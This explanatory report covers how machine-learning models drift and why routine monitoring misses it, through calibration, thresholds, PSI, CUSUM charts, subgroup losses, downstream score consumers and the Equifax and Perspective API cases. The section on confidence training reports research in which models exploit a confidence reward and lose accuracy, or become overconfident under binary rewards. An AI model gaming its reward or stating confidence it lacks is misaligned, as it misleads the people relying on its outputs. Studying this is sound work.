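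*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) proves a general form of this point for a family of sequential tests. These tests score each new case and keep a running total that grows as evidence builds that the data have changed. If two states of the world produce the same distribution of scores, no test in the family can distinguish them, however different they are otherwise.

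A detector can still miss changes in the data when it has access to the outcomes. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) tests a detector that uses a score based on both the input and the outcome. In simulated data, the detector responds to a shift in the average input and outcome, but not to a larger shift in a direction chosen so that the two movements offset each other in the score. Such a shift need not make predictions worse, so the example is stronger evidence of missed changes in the data than of missed losses of accuracy.

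Opposite errors can also cancel out in calibration figures. Suppose a model gives two sorts of command a confidence of 0.90, but is correct on 98% of one and 82% of the other. If a bin holds equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 90% and its calibration gap is zero. In one version of Laya, Brom and Weigang found an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 on the Portuguese commands, but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Chance inflates the ECE somewhat in small groups, but Brom and Weigang consider the difference too large to dismiss for that reason.

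### Training that rewards sounding sure

Training can weaken the link between a language model's confidence and its accuracy before any drift occurs. Once a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program marks as correct. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), this stage tends to worsen calibration even when it improves accuracy. One reason is that most benchmarks give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

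Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect and tested a remedy. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is p, whatever confidence the model states. Their alternative subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer stated with full confidence earns −1, while a wrong answer stated with confidence 0.5 earns −0.25. The expected reward is

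p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the model states its true probability of being right (q = p). It then equals p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The researchers trained copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They then tested the copies on that task and six others.

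| | Accuracy on the trained task | ECE on the trained task | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the usual reward had almost exactly the calibration error it would get by claiming 100% certainty every time. That error would equal its share of wrong answers, which was 37% on the trained task and 46% on the others. Its accuracy was nine points lower on the other tasks, but its stated confidence hardly changed. This comparison is between tasks, not months, but a monitor based on that model's stated confidence would miss the drop in accuracy in either case.

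Training on human preferences can also make a model overconfident. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like, and use its scores to train the first. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct, and that training on these scores leads to overconfidence.

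*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that a model can exploit a badly designed confidence reward and lose accuracy, mostly on harder questions. Even rewards that resist such exploitation can push the model towards overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the reward. A customer who has tuned a threshold to one version of a provider's model therefore can't assume that a confidence score of 0.95 will mean the same in the next version.

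### A promise with little slack

Calibration is a stated training goal for both Jev and Laya, and Jev comes close to it on the voice commands. Even with good calibration, a fixed threshold may stop working.

Firms typically use such a model with a gate, which is a confidence threshold. The software decides cases above the threshold alone, and a person handles the rest. The firm may promise, say, 95% accuracy on the cases the software decides alone. The slack is the actual accuracy on those cases minus the promised accuracy. If the software is right 96.2% of the time, the slack is 1.2 percentage points, and any larger drop in accuracy breaks the promise.

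Brom and Weigang tested whether such a promise holds across locales (a locale is a language as used in one country). Their data contain the same voice commands in 52 locales, and each question offered five possible meanings. They set Jev's threshold on 1,000 commands in US English and applied it to 1,000 other commands in each of the remaining 51 locales. To account for chance in the choice of commands, they repeated this with 2,000 random samples of the English set. They counted the promise as kept in a locale if the threshold fell short of 95% in at most 5% of the repetitions, after allowing for sampling error.

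Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale, but the promise held in only 8 of the 51 locales, whichever of three rules chose the threshold. In the other 43, the threshold fell short in 31% to 100% of the repetitions. The slack explains almost all of this. Jev's accuracy was 0.3 to 9.4 points lower than in English, and the promise held in all the locales where it fell by at most 1.1 points and in none where it fell by 1.2 or more.

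Jev's confidence must have fallen in the hardest languages. A low ECE leaves room for only a small difference between mean confidence and accuracy. In the locale that lost 9.4 points, mean confidence was therefore at least 4.8 points lower than in English. The promise broke because the threshold was so low that it accepted more than 99% of the English commands. Most of those were easy, and their high accuracy made up for the doubtful ones. A simplified case shows what happens when the doubtful ones become more common:

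| | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Commands with confidence 0.99, right 99% of the time | 90% | 80% |
| Commands with confidence 0.70, right 70% of the time | 10% | 20% |
| Accuracy if the gate accepts both | 96.1% | 93.2% |

Calibration is perfect in both columns, but accuracy in the second is below 95%. If the threshold were 0.95, a perfectly calibrated model would reach the promised 95% in any language, because each accepted command would have at least a 95% chance of being right. But people would have more work, because they would have to check 10% of the English commands and 20% of the others.

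Setting a new threshold in each language helps, but it can leave people with a lot of work. When Brom and Weigang did this for the original version of Laya, a much less accurate model, the promise held in 35 of 51 locales under the strictest rule. But in the median locale, the software then decided only 45 of every 1,000 commands by itself.

This experiment tested a change of language rather than a change over time, so it shows how a loss of accuracy uses up slack but not how quickly a deployed model loses accuracy. In a separate experiment, Brom and Weigang fed a frozen, fine-tuned Laya a stream of commands that changed partway through. Switching from Portuguese to English barely changed its accuracy among automatically decided cases. When they instead swapped the labels of two pairs of commands, so that the same text now called for a different answer, accuracy fell by 9.5 points. The swap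 didn't change the texts, so by the argument at the start of this section it could not have changed the distribution of the frozen model's confidence.

### When uncertainty gives a warning

Confidence often does fall when the inputs change. In the unaltered Lending Club data, the entropy of the 2008 model's predictions rose from 0.611 in 2009 to 0.765 in 2013 as the mix of borrowers and loans changed, which means the model became less sure, as one would hope. The same model became more sure when the author added noise, so the effect depends on where the new inputs fall. Confidence drops for cases near the boundary between two answers and rises for cases far to one side of it.

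Several drift detectors that work without labels use the first of these effects. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) presents a detector that counts how many cases fall in a classifier's region of uncertainty. On ten datasets, it caught drift with far fewer false alarms than detectors that react to any change in the inputs. *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (2021) presents a method that estimates a neural network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off, and retrains the network when that uncertainty changes.

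Uncertainty-based drift detection can catch changes in P(Y|X) without labels only if the inputs also change in a way that makes the model less certain. DataEval's *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, a guide to one software package, recommends the method too broadly for this purpose, though it does warn that the method may miss drift if the model stays confident while its predictions are wrong. Methods that estimate accuracy from confidence depend on similar conditions.

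Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, a paper from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, go further and argue that uncertainty can reveal drift before the error rate does. Their index for each case is

u = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the true answer)

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right in both January and February, but the probability it gives to those correct answers falls from 0.95 to 0.65. The error rate stays at 10%, while the index for the correct answers rises from 0.05 to 0.35. A little more drift could turn many of those answers into errors.

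The detector sorts the values of u into bins and tests whether the counts in two periods differ by more than chance would explain. All the errors go into one bin, so any change in the error rate must change the counts. A change among the correct answers also alters them, even if the error rate stays the same. Lu and colleagues conclude that their index is at least as sensitive as the error rate. That is true of the underlying proportions, but in a small sample, a test that covers several bins may be slower to detect a change in just one than a test of the error rate alone.

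Lu and colleagues compared their method with seven standard detectors by retraining a model whenever a detector raised an alarm and measuring the resulting accuracy. Their method ranked first in 17 of 24 comparisons when the model also kept learning between alarms, and in 15 of 24 when it did not. They tested it with three alarm thresholds and each of the others with one, which improved their method's chances of ranking first. Accuracy after retraining is also only an indirect measure of how early a detector gave warning.

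The index can give a warning earlier than the error rate, but it still has to wait for labels because it requires the true answer for every case. A bank that learns of a fraud from a dispute six weeks later could compute u only then. Whether the index warns earlier also depends on the kind of drift. In the example at the start of this section, where the inputs and scores stay fixed, the index and the error rate change together when the first group's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. The index changes first when the inputs shift towards cases that the model still gets right but with less certainty, or when new errors in one group offset new successes in another.

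## Why do routine checks report that nothing is wrong?

Some concept drift cannot be detected without true outcomes, but routine checks also miss changes that are present in the data they use. A measure may barely respond to the change that matters to a consumer of the model's output, or an average may hide a group for which the model has become much worse. A baseline may move along with the drift, and an alarm designed for large jumps may miss a small, lasting shift. But more sensitive checks flag many harmless shifts, and staff learn to ignore the alarms.

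### A tiny index, and half as many blocks again

Banks often use the population stability index, or PSI, to check whether today's customers or scores resemble those a model was built on. An analyst sorts cases into bins, such as ranges of scores, and compares the share in each bin:

PSI = the sum over all bins of (p − q) · ln(p / q)

Here q is a bin's share when the team built the model and p is its share today. A bin adds nothing to the PSI if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Some products set the upper threshold lower. For example, Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a software guide, treats 0.2 as a severe difference.

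There is little support for the limits of 0.1 and 0.25 beyond habit. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to an example that Lewis gave in 1994 without linking them to any particular size of shift or to sampling error. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) also notes that people use them without reference to error rates.

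Those error rates vary greatly with the number of cases. When Potgieter and colleagues drew samples of 50 from an unchanged population with ten equal bins, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of them. With samples of 200, it practically never did. They also simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.1, and the PSI almost never reached 0.25 at 500 cases. They count that as a failure, but a large sample should give a value near 0.1. Whether a shift of that size justifies a new model depends on the harm it does, which the PSI doesn't measure.

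Suppose the imaginary bank's fraud scorer used to give 2% of payments a score of 0.90 or above, the level at which the bank blocks them, and now gives 3% such a score. With one bin on each side of the threshold,

PSI = (0.03 − 0.02) · ln(0.03 / 0.02) + (0.97 − 0.98) · ln(0.97 / 0.98) ≈ 0.004

The PSI is far below any alarm level, even though the bank now blocks 30,000 payments in every million instead of 20,000. The share of payments blocked would have to rise to about 8.6% for the PSI to reach 0.1. With ten equal bins, the change would be even harder to detect. If the new high scores came from payments that were already in the top tenth, no bin's share would change and the PSI would be zero.

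Chance can't explain a change this large. In an unchanged population with two bins, the number of cases times the PSI exceeds 3.84 only about one time in 20, and here, with a million payments, it exceeds 4,000. But replacing the customary limits with a significance test would flag changes too small to matter. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although few lenders would care about the difference.

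A better check bases its tolerance on how much change the consumer can accept. Du Pisanie and colleagues review one measure that uses the largest relative change in any bin, |p − q| / q. It equals 0.5 in the blocking example, so a bank that tolerates 10% growth would get an alarm. The bank can also leave out bins where the score never affects a decision. However, very small bins trigger this alarm easily.

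The weighted effect size that du Pisanie and colleagues recommend as a replacement would still miss the extra blocks, because it comes to 0.07 in this example, below their suggested limit of 0.1. Potgieter and colleagues sensibly let the user set a tolerance for each bin, but their recommended formula shrinks the tolerance as the sample grows. For a million payments and the settings they use on real portfolios, the tolerance would be about 0.01 percentage points, so trivial changes would set off alarms again. For the automatic block, the bank could simply count blocked payments each day and compare the count with what its complaints staff can handle.

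### Losses confined to one group

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 75% for 5% of customers and stays the same for everyone else. Overall accuracy drops by one point, so a check with a two-point tolerance passes. Reporting accuracy by region or age would help only if the affected customers shared a region or age group.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, present a method called SHIFT that searches for such groups. The user first chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss worth knowing about. The method then splits the change in a group's error rate into two parts:

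- the change caused by covariate shift within the group;
- the change caused by a new relation between inputs and outcomes, measured on the new mix of inputs (which they call outcome shift).

A search through many groups will nearly always find one that did badly by chance. SHIFT therefore uses part of the data to pick the group that seems worst affected and the rest to test whether that group's loss exceeds the tolerance. If it does, a second stage tests whether a shift in one or a few variables could account for the loss, and flags every explanation the data can't rule out. A small dataset rules out few explanations, so a flag suggests what to investigate but doesn't establish a cause.

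In simulations where only one group was affected, SHIFT detected the covariate shift in 94% of datasets and the outcome shift in 56%. The better of two general-purpose tests managed 46% and 26%. The researchers then tried SHIFT on two real prediction tasks:

| | Public health insurance coverage | Unplanned return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model was trained | Nebraska | An academic hospital |
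| Where it was then used | Louisiana | A safety-net hospital |
| Average fall in accuracy | 13.7% | 6.1% |
| Fall in a group that SHIFT found | 19.4% | 15.4% |
| That group's share of the new data | 50.6% | 41.8% |

For the hospitals, SHIFT flagged the number of emergency-department visits under both kinds of shift. The two hospitals extracted that number from their records differently. Once the researchers corrected the extraction, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any group, so part of the problem lay in the data feed.

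For insurance, the researchers compared retraining the whole model with updating it only for the affected group and the variables SHIFT had flagged. The original model's AUROC in Louisiana was 0.692. Full retraining raised it to 0.730 and the targeted update raised it to 0.748, though the uncertainty ranges of the two updates overlap. In one group, full retraining scored 0.418 and the targeted update scored 0.664. The researchers picked that group because full retraining did badly there, so this comparison favors the targeted update.

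Both cases compare different places rather than different dates, and SHIFT requires true outcomes. The groups it found also contained around half of the people, so the cases provide little evidence about small groups, which are the easiest for an average to hide.

Random checks usually label too few cases to detect drift in a small group of inputs. If drift affects 1% of inputs and a team checks 20 random cases a week, it will see an affected case about once every five weeks. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) describes a method that divides the labelling budget between areas near past large errors and areas that nobody has checked recently. The method then tracks the errors with a moving average that gives recent results more weight.

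In simulations with sudden drift in 1% of the input space, this method shortened the wait for an alarm by 39% on average compared with random sampling. Weak drift still took a long time to find. When the drift was as large as the ordinary noise in the outcome, the best setting needed 105 to 120 rounds of 20 labels, and the method would have raised a false alarm about every 200 rounds even without drift. Gradual drift took longer still. The simulations also allowed any input to be labeled, while a bank can investigate only payments that customers make.

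### A baseline that follows the drift

Many checks compare the latest month with the few months before it. Suppose the share of payments that the bank blocks starts at 2% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a month. One check compares each month with the average of the previous three, and another compares it with the launch month. Both allow a difference of up to 0.25 points.

| Months since launch | Share blocked | Rise over the previous three months' average | Rise since launch |
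|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.3% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 12 | 2.6% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |

The rolling check would never raise an alarm at this rate of increase, while the fixed check raises one in month six. But a fixed baseline will eventually raise an alarm about any lasting change, including a harmless one. A team can use both checks, and add a comparison with the same month a year earlier if its figures are seasonal.

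Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, object more generally that a detector compares two stretches, or windows, of past cases, and someone has to choose where each begins and ends. In their example, a quantity's mean climbs gradually from 0 to 10 while its standard deviation stays at 1. If the analyst cuts the record in the middle, the means of the two halves differ by about 5, half the actual change. If the cut comes near the end, the later window describes the present well, but the earlier one mixes cases from almost the whole history.

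They conclude that drift detection is ill-posed, partly because of the windows and partly because nobody can verify the alarms. Real data rarely include a record of when drift happened, so researchers often judge a detector by whether accuracy improves when its alarms trigger retraining, as Lu and colleagues did in the comparison described earlier. But retraining on fresh data may improve accuracy even if the alarm was false, and detectors that raise more alarms tend to do better, up to a point.

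The example of the climbing mean doesn't support quite so strong a conclusion. The choice of cut changes the apparent size of the drift, but every cut shown reveals a clear difference. The experiments also contain evidence of real change. They tested many models on 11 streams of data, including three versions of a random forest. One was trained once, on the first 100 cases, one was retrained repeatedly on only the latest batch, and one was retrained repeatedly on all past cases. The table shows accuracy on four of the streams, including the accuracy of a crude rule that always repeats the last outcome.

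| Stream | Repeat the last outcome | Never retrained | Retrained on the latest batch | Retrained on all past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 84.8% | 62.6% | 81.9% | 78.2% |
| Keystrokes | 6.7% | 51.9% | 81.7% | 82.3% |
| Insects, gradual drift | 15.9% | 19.3% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Ozone | 90.2% | 92.3% | 91.6% | 92.6% |

The electricity result is weak evidence of drift, because neighbouring cases often have the same outcome and predicting a repeat of the last outcome beats all three forests. The keystroke result is stronger evidence. Predicting a repeat almost always fails there, yet a forest trained on the latest 50 cases does far better than one trained on the first 100, so the recent cases must have contained something that the early ones lacked.

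The case against using detectors to schedule retraining is stronger. Gower-Winter and colleagues also updated the two retrained forests on the same schedule as two more elaborate adaptive models, one of which has built-in drift detectors. One of the forests came first on each of the 11 streams. Training on only the latest batch was best on three streams and training on all past data was best on eight, so someone still had to choose the training window.

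Simple retraining did so well partly because true outcomes were available almost at once. A bank that waits months for disputes can't retrain every 50 payments on settled outcomes. Retraining the fraud scorer also gives the owners of the credit-limit model no warning that a score of 0.20 may now mean something different. Gower-Winter and colleagues still see a use for detection, and they want detectors to identify where and how data have changed.

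Their objection holds for the general question "has drift occurred?", which has no definite answer until someone chooses which periods to compare. A narrower question, such as whether March's error rate was more than one percentage point above the rate at launch, can be answered once the outcomes are known. It specifies the measure, both periods and the tolerance, and a bank can choose all of these to suit the people and systems that use the score.

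### Small shifts that last

Even with a fixed baseline, an alarm may respond too slowly. A common design is the Shewhart chart, which factories have long used to monitor production. It plots each new reading and raises an alarm if it falls more than three standard deviations from the normal mean. The chart tests each reading separately, so ten slightly high readings in a row raise no alarm.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. It first converts each reading x into y, the number of standard deviations above the normal mean. It then updates two running totals, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

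upper total = max(0, previous upper total + y − k)

lower total = max(0, previous lower total − y − k)

An alarm sounds when either total exceeds a limit h. The allowance k pulls both totals back towards zero when nothing has changed, and is usually set to half the shift the team wants to catch. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, each reading in a run exactly one standard deviation too high adds 0.5 to the upper total, which passes 5 on the eleventh reading.

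Real readings vary, so the standard comparison is the average number of readings before an alarm. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these figures for independent, normally distributed readings:

| Lasting shift in the mean | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None, so every alarm is false | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
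| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

If a team records a figure weekly, the Shewhart chart would take about three years to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while the CUSUM would take less than nine months. The CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms. Extra rules, such as an alarm after a run of readings on one side of the mean, make a Shewhart chart quicker, but according to the chapter they greatly increase its false alarms.

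The Shewhart chart is slightly faster than a CUSUM chart at detecting large jumps. *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture (Bourazas, 2026), recommends running both. It also cites a proof that no chart with the same false alarm rate detects a shift of a given size faster on average than a CUSUM tuned to that size. Sequential tests of a model's risk also accumulate evidence as a CUSUM does.

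A CUSUM chart needs a fixed normal mean. If the team recalculates that mean every month from recent data, the mean will follow slow drift and the chart will miss it, just as the rolling check did.

### Harmless shifts and ignored alarms

If a bank charted everything it records, even good charts would produce many false alarms. Suppose it monitors 200 inputs daily, each with a Shewhart chart that raises a false alarm once in 370 readings. It would get nearly 200 false alarms a year. If two inputs had a harmful shift that year and each set off one alarm, about one alarm in a hundred would be worth acting on.

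The true number of false alarms could be much higher, because the figure of 370 holds only if each day's reading is independent of the last. Shopping habits persist from day to day, so a high reading tends to follow another high one. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38 when neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the ones before it and chart the prediction errors.

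Real but harmless changes also trigger many alarms. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues slightly shifted a variable that had no effect on the outcome and that the model did not use. Three standard tests for shifts flagged the change. SHIFT did not, because it tests for loss of accuracy rather than any change in the data.

Singh and colleagues warn that alarms about negligible shifts cause alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to warnings, but they did not measure the effect. In a related case, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts. Those alerts concerned patients rather than drift, but a monitoring team with hundreds of false alarms could easily switch off its alerts too.

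Teams can reduce the number of alarms by dropping charts on variables that no model uses and by setting a minimum harm before an alarm reaches anyone. They can also raise the CUSUM's limit, h. For an upward CUSUM with k = 0.5, raising h from 3.5 to 5.1 lengthens the average time between false alarms from 200 readings to 1,000. The average wait to detect a shift of one standard deviation grows only from about 7 readings to 10, and for half a standard deviation from about 22 to 39, according to a formula in Bourazas's lecture. With weekly readings, the bank would get a false alarm about every 19 years instead of every four, but would take about 17 weeks longer on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation.

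## What happens when another system takes a slightly wrong output as fact?

A drift alarm reaches the team that runs the model, but the systems that use the model's output usually receive only the output, often without some of the information originally attached to it.

### The path of a score of 0.62

Suppose version 14 of the imaginary bank's fraud scorer gives a customer's payment to a foreign hotel a score of 0.62. The scorer is well calibrated, so about 38 in every 100 payments with this score are genuine. Three pieces of software then handle the result:

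| Step | What the software passes on | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system compares the score with the bank's thresholds | Hold for review: yes | The uncertainty: scores of 0.51 and 0.89 give the same "yes" |
| A nightly job writes the result to the customer database | held = yes, fraud_score = 0.62 | The model version and the intended use |
| The credit-limit model reads three months of scores | The customer's average score | The date of the high score, and which payment it belonged to |

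An investigator phones the customer, who confirms the booking, and the bank releases the payment, but nobody changes the stored score. If the customer made 59 other payments in those three months and each scored 0.01, this one genuine hotel payment doubles the average from 0.010 to 0.020. The credit-limit model treats that average as a sign of risk. A program that read "held = yes" as "fraud" would do worse, because it would be wrong for 38 of every 100 payments with this score.

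The missing version number matters when the bank replaces the scorer. If version 15 scores the same kind of payment at 0.45, the three-month averages mix two scales, and nothing in the database shows where the scale changed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, lists predictions stored as bare numbers among the warning signs of a badly designed system. It recommends storing each prediction with information about how to use it and about the model that produced it.

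### Thresholds that fail without any drift

The first step, turning a score into a yes or no, can cause problems even if the data never change. To deliver a promised accuracy of, say, 95% on automated decisions, a firm normally sets its threshold using a sample of labelled cases. The simplest method, the point estimate, tries thresholds from lowest to highest and keeps the first one at which accuracy on the accepted sample cases reaches the promised level.

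Brom and Weigang compared this method with Learn then Test, which uses a statistical bound, in 190 combinations of model, data and target. For each combination, they treated a fixed set of cases as the whole population, drew thousands of calibration samples from it, set a threshold on each sample and checked that threshold's accuracy on the whole population. They counted a method as failing if its threshold clearly fell short of the promised accuracy in more than 5% of the draws. The point estimate failed in 147 of the 190 combinations, and Learn then Test failed in none.

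| Model | Evaluations | Draws that fell short, point estimate | Draws that fell short, Learn then Test | Automated per 1,000, point estimate | Automated per 1,000, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 29.0% | 1.2% | 659 | 478 |
| Laya, original versions | 82 | 47.7% | 1.0% | 277 | 89 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 90 | 32.1% | 1.7% | 737 | 652 |

The point estimate fails because it ignores sampling error. Suppose a threshold accepts 500 cases in the sample and 475 of them, or 95%, are correct. The accuracy of a sample that size typically differs from the true accuracy by about one percentage point. The method stops at the first threshold where sample accuracy reaches 95%, so the true accuracy there tends to be close to 95% and is about as likely to fall just below the promise as just above it. More labels make the shortfall smaller but barely change the odds of one. The point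 estimate did well mainly where the promise was easy to keep, such as 95% for Jev on English commands.

Learn then Test starts at the strictest threshold and works down. At each threshold, it computes the probability of getting at least that many correct answers if the true accuracy were only 95%. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the method moves to the next one. Otherwise, it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed. With 500 accepted cases, a threshold needs 484 correct answers (96.8%) to pass, so 475 (95%) is too few. Testing many thresholds does not add to the risk, because the method can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one passed, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

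Guaranteeing accuracy reduces automation, as the last two columns of the table show, and requires more labels. Even if every accepted case is correct, Learn then Test needs 59 labelled, accepted cases to guarantee 95% accuracy and 299 to guarantee 99%. With only 250 labelled cases and a 99% target, it automated nothing. The point estimate still set thresholds, but they fell short of the target in 50% to 65% of the trials.

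The bound also holds only for cases like those in the sample. Brom and Weigang repeated six of their checks on new commands from the same collection, and Learn then Test's guarantee failed in two of them. In the worse of the two, the fine-tuned Laya's overall accuracy was 97.5% on the old commands and 96.5% on the new ones. That one-point drop was enough to make a 99% guarantee fail in 30% of the draws.

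### Consumers that the owner does not know about

Once the nightly job has written the score to the customer database, anyone with access can use it. An analyst in marketing might find the fraud_score column and exclude customers with high average scores from a loyalty offer. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that take a model's output as an input without the model owner's knowledge. Unless something stops them, engineers under deadline pressure will use the most convenient signal.

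The owner can't warn consumers it doesn't know about. If the fraud team learns that its scores have been too high for travellers since March, it can tell the review team and the owners of the credit-limit model, but it won't know to tell the marketing analyst. The team also can't measure the total harm, because its list of consumers is incomplete. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions or formal service agreements, which force a new consumer to identify itself before it can read the scores.

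Fixing an error can also cause new errors in systems that had compensated for it. Suppose the scorer gives travellers 0.20 where 0.10 would be right, and another team compensates by halving travellers' scores before using them. That works until the fraud team fixes the scorer. It then gives travellers the correct 0.10, but the other team's code still halves it to 0.05. Sculley and colleagues describe longer chains of such patches, in which improving any one component can make the whole system worse. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old signal until the teams that use it have tested the new one, though the frozen copy goes stale and someone has to maintain both.

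### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

The best-documented case of downstream users relying on wrong scores comes from Equifax, one of the three major US credit bureaus. It sells lenders credit scores and attributes (facts computed from a person's credit file, such as the age of the oldest account).

On 17 March 2022, Equifax put test code into a server that calculated scores for its customers. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), the code made some calculations use a fixed date instead of the current one. This could produce wrong values for attributes that depend on the current date, such as the number of credit inquiries in the past month. The server passed these attributes to scoring formulas such as FICO's, the most widely used in the United States. The formulas had not changed, but they now had wrong inputs. The error lasted until 8 April.

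Equifax's own analysis found more than 600,000 people whose scores were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (National Mortgage Professional, 2022) reports an anonymous industry source's figures for mortgage applicants. About 88% of their scores were unaffected, under 9% changed by 10 points or less, under 3% by 11 to 20 points, and under 1% by more than 20. Even if every change had been in the same direction and the changes of more than 20 points had averaged 50, the mean score would have moved by only about two points, so a lender watching its monthly average would probably have seen nothing unusual.

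Lenders and insurers used the scores as they arrived. They charged more for some loans and policies than they would have with correct data, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024). Some lenders had also built their own scores from the data, as Equifax (2022) acknowledged, so the error affected scores that Equifax never calculated.

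Equifax discovered the error in March, but the industry source said that lenders first heard about it around 20 May, six weeks after the fix. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General dates the notice to lenders and insurers with potentially harmed customers to that summer. Equifax's web statement of 2 August, reported in *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans* (Singhal, 2022), did not say how many people the error had affected. By then many of the loans had been running for months, and a corrected score does not change the interest rate in a signed contract. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that lowered their customers' rates, and dozens did so.

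Equifax argued that a changed score often makes no difference because lenders also consider income, savings and existing debts. It said only a small number of people may have received a different decision. That is plausible for approvals, since most applicants are not within a few points of a cut-off. A wrong score is more likely to change the interest rate if a lender has several rate bands, because each band adds a cut-off. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have been offered worse terms, but the true number remains uncertain.

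In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million. The CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) explains that the penalty also covered other violations, including failures in handling disputes and reports of identity theft, so it does not measure the harm from the wrong scores. On 17 August 2026 a federal court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement of a class action about the scores alone, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The settlement covers about four million people, who would each get about $25 before legal fees if everyone claims. Equifax denies wrongdoing. The final hearing is set for 22 January 2027, according to ConsumerAffairs.

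Businesses with money at stake accepted partly wrong scores for three weeks and learned of the problem from the supplier. The fault was sudden, so the case doesn't show how quickly models decay, but a gradual change of the same size would have given these businesses even less reason to check the scores.

### Rankings that changed with the scorer

A supplier can also change a scorer on purpose. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without offering fixed versions or a log of changes, so stored scores had no record of which version produced them.

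Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by scoring old texts again. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to provoke language models into toxic replies. Its creators had scored it by September 2020 and counted an opening as toxic if it scored above 0.5. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in February 2023, the average fell from 0.29 to 0.19, and the number of toxic openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (They describe this as a drop of 49%, but the counts give 46%.)

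The change also affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models. HELM scored each model's replies when it added the model and kept the result, so its ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. The replies themselves stayed the same when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them:

| Model | Share of replies scored toxic, before and after | Rank, before and after (1 = least toxic) |
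|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7%, then 9.0% | 35, then 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4%, then 9.5% | 32, then 27 |
| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 9.6%, then 9.6% | 30, then 32 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 10.1%, then 10.1% | 31, then 34 |

Scores changed for 13 models, but 24 changed rank, so at least 11 moved only because other models' scores changed. In a ranking, an error in one model's score can also change the rank of models whose own scores are correct.

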